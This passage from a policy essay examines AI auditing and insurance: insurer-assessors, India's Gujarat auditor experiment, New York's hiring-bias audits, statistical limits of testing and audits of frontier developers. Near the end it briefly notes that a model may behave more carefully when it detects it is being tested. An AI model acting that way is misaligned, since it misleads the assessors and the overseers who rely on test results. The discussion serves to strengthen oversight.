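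They do allow one exception that is important for Dawson. Past data may help insurers price performance guarantees in narrow areas where companies have used AI for some time. Armilla's original product warranty was a guarantee of this general kind. The pessimistic argument is therefore weaker for a chatbot that only answers questions about bank fees than for an agent that can take actions across a company's systems.

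Cristian Trout replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). He is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which competes with Armilla in AI insurance. He says that he finished the research before joining and that AIUC did not fund it, but the company would benefit if readers agreed with him.

Trout's best evidence is that cyber insurers have started to improve. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of waiting for an annual questionnaire, and they have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Szpruch had seen the same change in the most advanced insurers, which he said had essentially become cybersecurity companies.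 Matthew McDermott of the consultancy Access Partnership told the panel that cyber insurance had helped to normalise security controls and planning for incidents. So the market did encourage some better practice, but it took a long time and mostly did so by setting a minimum.

Trout also argues that crude premiums can do some good. If premiums rise with a company's size and how much it uses AI, the company pays more as it takes on more risk, which may discourage reckless growth. But such premiums give the bank no reason to choose the more accurate of two chatbots, the choice Dawson wants assessments to influence.

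Some of Trout's older examples are more encouraging about insurers' ability to set prices. In the 1970s, he writes, nuclear insurers expected roughly one serious incident for every 400 years of reactor operation. Their estimate proved about right, while a government report's estimate of one in 20,000 years far understated the risk. The insurers had very little past data, so AI insurers may not need decades of claims before they can set a useful price. But governments inspect few industries as much as nuclear power, and it is hard to separate the insurers' contribution from the regulators'.

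Trout's example of workplace injuries has the same difficulty. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after insurers' engineers and inspectors began working on the problem. Insurers took up this work because laws in the 1910s had clearly made employers liable. Trout himself wants transparency rules and clearer liability for AI, and warns that insurers may otherwise find it safer to invest in lawyers than in preventing harm. He and his opponents disagree about how much insurers can achieve, but neither side expects them to achieve this without government action.

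### An experiment with paid auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required plants that could pollute heavily to submit yearly audits by outside firms, which the plants chose and paid. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years with the state's pollution regulator.

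Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a flat fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
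- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Reports under the old system were very unreliable. For particulate air pollution, auditors reported only 7 per cent of ordinary plants above the legal limit, while the engineers' repeat measurements put 59 per cent above it. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings falsely showed compliance. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, but a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly $800, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

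Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report false compliance. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so hiring better auditors does not alone explain the improvement. Average pollution at the plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary).

The finding that pollution fell warrants more caution than the finding that reporting changed. The fall came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. A few extremely dirty plants also raised the estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for the worst violations. Accurate reports therefore seem to have changed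 behaviour mostly at plants that risked severe penalties.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They also explain that the changes depend on each other, because a higher fee alone could enrich a dishonest auditor, and repeat measurements would be less effective if plants could still choose a lenient firm.

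Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and rechecking in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the research. Software now assigns the auditors and the plants pay a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the experimenters' research network. The plants still pay, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

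For AI, this suggests that a vendor can pay for an assessment as long as it doesn't choose the assessor. When a large customer demands an audit and leaves the vendor to arrange it, the incentives resemble those of Gujarat's old system. A regulator, a group of buyers or a certification scheme could instead keep a list of qualified assessors, assign them and collect a standard fee. The fee would have to cover the cost of testing. A second assessor could rerun some of the tests. This should be easier than revisiting a factory if the vendor keeps a copy of the version the first assessor examined.

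An insurer could also choose the assessor, and it has a reason to want accurate results because it pays the claims. But a vendor that can choose its insurer may look for one that uses lenient assessors, much as cyber insurance customers looked for undemanding insurers. A common rule for assigning assessors would address this better than letting each insurer make its own.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than for pollution. An assessor may need weeks to understand a complicated system, and a specialist in medical software may know little about banking. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to learn about a client. An AI scheme could assign specialists at random within their own fields and keep them with a vendor for a few years.

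Gujarat also had a legal duty to submit audits, numerical pollution limits and a regulator that could shut plants down. AI assessors often have no equivalent limits to apply, so Dawson has good reason to care about common criteria. But Gujarat's auditors had clear limits set by someone else, and many still reported false readings. Even if Appia's specifications were excellent, vendors could still buy misleading assessments against them unless someone also controls how assessors get their work and checks what they report.

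## What are the strongest criticisms of AI auditing, and can his case answer them?

Armilla can assess a chatbot, guarantee its performance and insure the company behind it, whereas Gujarat's auditors sold only a report. Armilla therefore has more reasons than those auditors had to want a favourable result, but it can also lose money when a report is wrong.

### Can the assessor also be the insurer?

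Armilla often isn't a third party under a strict definition. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, reserve that term for reviewers who have no contract with the organisation they examine. They call an assessor under contract to that organisation a second party, though they admit the line can be unclear in practice. When a vendor hires Armilla to assess the vendor's own product, the assessment is second-party by this definition. If a customer such as a bank hired Armilla instead, the vendor would have much less influence over the result.

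The best reply is that an insurer that approves a bad chatbot may have to pay the claims, whereas an auditor who earns only a fee gets paid whether or not the product later fails. Dawson came close to this argument in March 2026 when he wrote that insurance introduces "real economic consequences", but he was writing about pressure on the AI industry and did not apply the point to assessors.

Armilla does seem to give up some business for this reason. In written answers that Buckley published after the techUK panel, the company said it had declined to cover applicants whose controls were immature and whose risk it couldn't confidently assess. It often sends such applicants to partners who sell advice, compliance software or legal help, and may cover them later.

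However, an insurer has a financial reason to prevent only the losses it would have to pay. In the invented policy for the bank's chatbot, the underwriter saw a 4 per cent chance of a $500,000 loss. Suppose a thorough assessment costs the insurer $8,000 more than a superficial one and leads to fixes that halve the risk. With full cover, the thorough assessment is worth the extra cost because it saves $10,000 a year in expected claims. If the policy pays at most $100,000, the saving is only $2,000, so the insurer is better off with the superficial assessment. If the policy excludes wrong advice about fees, the insurer saves nothing. According to Buckley's summary of the panel, insurers can currently exclude AI risks broadly, so this could happen often.

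Reinsurers also weaken the incentive. Armilla's backers include Swiss Re, Chaucer and Axis Capital, and the more of each claim they pay, the less a mistake costs Armilla directly, though it could still lose their support. An insurer wants to know a product's worst flaws before selling a policy, but once the policy is in force, a damning report could help someone sue the customer, and the insurer might have to pay. The incentive to be candid is therefore weaker in follow-up assessments, which a frequently changing product needs.

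Anyone relying on an insurer's assessment should know what the policy excludes, how much it pays and who bears the loss. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. It also calls for new ways of paying auditors, which fits the results from Gujarat. Dawson did not make these proposals, but they would strengthen his case.

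### Competing on price

Szpruch warned the techUK panel that without rigorous standards, AI assurance would probably become a box-ticking exercise in which assessors compete on price. His prediction is plausible because a vendor may want the certificate more than the findings, and its customers can't easily tell how careful the assessment was. If one firm reads 5,000 of the chatbot's answers and another reads 200, both can report that the chatbot is accurate, but the second can charge far less.

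There is little agreement yet on what careful work involves. Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance, who agreed that its purpose is to establish whether AI systems and their makers deserve trust but described no common set of activities. Some with a background in financial services wanted to keep the word "audit" for work with defined standards and consequences, while others used it with clients as a convenient label. Interviewees generally supported certifying practitioners but disagreed about who should do it. Some feared that standards would narrow what assessors look for.

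Groves and colleagues recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms and shared professional norms. Some professions go further and require a licence or protect a job title by law. A licence that a regulator can withdraw gives an assessor a reason to turn down bad work, which a training certificate alone does not. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes something similar for firms, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke a firm's accreditation.

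In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) want a permanent board for a different reason. They argue that creating fixed standards is "actively harmful", because inconsistent standards multiply and quickly go out of date. They note that in less than a year, ChatGPT moved to a new underlying model and gained the ability to interpret and produce images. A standard written for the original product would not have covered much of what the later one could do. Their board would keep revising audit methods and have auditors examine how a company builds its systems, since tampering with training data may leave no visible trace in the finished model.

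Dawson proposes to address fragmented standards with common criteria under neutral, open governance, which he hopes the Appia Foundation will provide. An open body can revise its specifications, so it could answer the objection about fixed standards if it works quickly enough. Szpruch's objection would be harder for it to answer. Criteria can require 5,000 test questions, but someone still has to catch the assessor who asks 200, and Dawson's argument depends on a body with the power to do that.

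Early evidence suggests that one procedure can work for very different systems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that combines interviews, a scoring guide and a standard report. The researchers tried it on a tool that tags documents at a large company and on another that helps a public agency allocate housing. They found problems particular to each system, and six outside experts viewed the procedure broadly favourably. But the researchers ran both trials themselves. A harder test would be to have two competing firms assess the same system and see whether they reached the same verdict.

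### New York's bias audits

New York City created demand for AI audits before anyone had settled these questions. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require independent audits of commercial AI systems. Employers that use software to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

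The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

If a tool selects 28 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. If a tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

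Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An example in the Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit* shows why the combinations matter. A tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and women overall have a ratio of 0.82, just above the usual threshold, but Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. Only 12 of the applicants are Asian women, however, so two more high scores among them would raise their ratio to 0.56.

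An employer could keep using that tool without breaking Local Law 144. The law requires no specific action after a bad result, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), though anti-discrimination laws still apply. The city does not approve auditors or set requirements for test data. But it bars auditors with a material financial interest in the employer or vendor, which might exclude an insurer that had already guaranteed the tool. Audits need not cover age or disability, and auditors can omit the ratio for any group making up less than 2 per cent of the data.

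Employers also largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. The law applies only if the tool replaces human judgement or "substantially" assists it, so two employers could use the same product and disagree about whether it is covered. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors.

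#### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents in late 2023, as a job seeker might. They checked 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software and others may have decided that the law didn't cover it. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Because outsiders can't tell which employers should have published an audit, nobody can calculate the rate of compliance.

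The published results looked very good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues suggest this was because the city's fines could reach about $547,500 a year, while a published report showing bias could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. They can't prove that employers hid bad results, but the interviews make it likely that some did.

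Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find, 116 by November 2024, for *Auditing the Audits* (2025). They warn that missing demographic data could conceal many ratios below 0.8. They illustrate the ratio with a tool that selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the ratio for women is exactly 0.8. If another 20 rejected applicants hadn't stated their sex and all were women, the true ratio would be 40/120 divided by 50/100, or 0.67.

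New York City did little to catch weak audits. New York State's comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. The comptroller's staff also made test calls about hiring software to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent never reached the responsible department. The city has agreed to make most of the changes the comptroller recommended.

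This record suggests that legal demand alone may not produce useful audits. Dawson can fairly reply that the law lacked the agreed criteria he wants. He could also argue that private purchasing would avoid one of the law's failures, because a bank can refuse to buy a chatbot until it has seen the audit report. That argument follows from his emphasis on procurement, though he has not made it about New York. It doesn't help job applicants, who have no say in which software an employer buys. It also doesn't remove the legal risk of commissioning an audit, since a private report that finds bias could end up in court too.

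### What a clean test leaves open

Even an honest assessor with good criteria can learn only a limited amount from a test. If a system's true failure rate is p and each answer is independent, the probability of 500 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.006. At 95 per cent confidence, 500 correct answers with no failures therefore still allow a failure rate of up to about 0.6 per cent, or 6,000 failures in a million uses. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit.

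Lowering that limit to one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 questions answered without a mistake. A person who spent two minutes checking each answer would need 1,000 hours. Software can check answers much faster, but then someone has to find out how often the software is wrong.

A mediocre product can also score well by chance. A chatbot that gets one answer in 1,000 wrong has about a 61 per cent chance of a perfect score on 500 questions. If the vendor pays for two such tests and publishes the better result, the chance that the published score is perfect rises to about 85 per cent. Buyers should therefore ask for every assessment a vendor has commissioned, including any it abandoned.

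These calculations assume that the test questions resemble real use, but customers who try to trick a chatbot don't ask typical questions. Conditions can also change. Sue Turner, a director at an insurance company, reminded the techUK panel of the property firm Zillow, whose house-pricing algorithm worked in testing. According to Buckley, Zillow then lost $300 million when market conditions differed from those in the algorithm's training data.

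#### The case for continuous monitoring

An audit's findings can depend heavily on when it takes place, as a hiring system in Barcelona shows. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) studied about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies at the city's employment agency between 2017 and 2022. Staff search for candidates on a commercial platform and choose a shortlist by hand. Overall, outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for mid-salary jobs women's impact ratio for shortlisting was 0.786. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit from 2017 would have been a poor guide to the system's outcomes in 2022.

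The study can't establish how much the software contributed, because the vendor did not disclose how it matched candidates and the data didn't include their qualifications or experience. Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas, also sells continuous monitoring. Her figures are still reasonable evidence for it, though the study appeared almost four years after the last record in its data.

*Frontier AI Auditing* says an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, look again after a major update or incident, and use software to watch for smaller changes in between.

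Monitoring would also increase the sample. If an assessor checked 500 of the chatbot's real answers each week, the sample would reach 26,000 in a year. If the assessor found no mistakes and the system did not change, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall to about 0.012 per cent. After a significant change, the assessor would have to start counting again.

Dawson appears to accept this argument. The techUK panel he sat on said in its written answers that insurers need reliable ways to check that systems still meet the criteria after an assessment. It also suggested policies that pay out automatically when a system's performance drops below an agreed level. These policies would need records that nobody can alter, because the vendor or the bank would normally hold the data and either might want to hide a failure. Monitoring makes an assessment much more useful, but someone independent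 has to choose which answers to check.

### Auditing the makers of the models

Companies that develop the most capable models are harder to audit because much of the relevant evidence is inside the company. In January 2026, Miles Brundage and co-authors proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts examine a developer's whole organisation, including its security, its decisions about safety, the systems it uses internally and its public products. Depending on the audit, they might study a model's internal workings, read training and governance records and interview staff.

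The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| Level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | The best current practice and a baseline for all frontier developers. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. |
| 2 | A near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors see more confidential information and take less on trust. |
| 3 | Deeper checks that are not yet feasible. |
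| 4 | Also not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. |

A similar scale for ordinary products would help a bank, for example, tell whether an assessor had tested the chatbot thoroughly or mostly read the vendor's documents.

Some developers already give outside assessors confidential information, typically under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers can substantially influence when these assessments happen, what they cover and what gets published. Even if an assessor's work is thorough, the public might see only the favourable findings.

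More access does not solve every problem with testing. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects signs of a test, its results will overstate how well it behaves in use, and more tests of the same kind won't correct the error.

Auditing the products Dawson writes about requires less access than this. A bank can check a product's answers about fees without seeing the underlying model's weights. It may still need to know how the vendor's software works, which the Barcelona agency couldn't find out. The bank's best chance to insist on that information is before it signs the contract, so Dawson's advice to assess before buying is sound here.

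Whether a model detects that it is being tested also matters less for a chatbot that only answers questions. If the chatbot misquotes an overdraft fee, the cause is probably missing or misread information, and an assessor can check real conversations instead of staging a test. Detection matters more for an agent that can move money, because the assessor needs to know whether the agent will stay within its limits when it detects no test. Armilla markets its insurance to companies deploying such agents, so it can't leave this problem to the AI laboratories.
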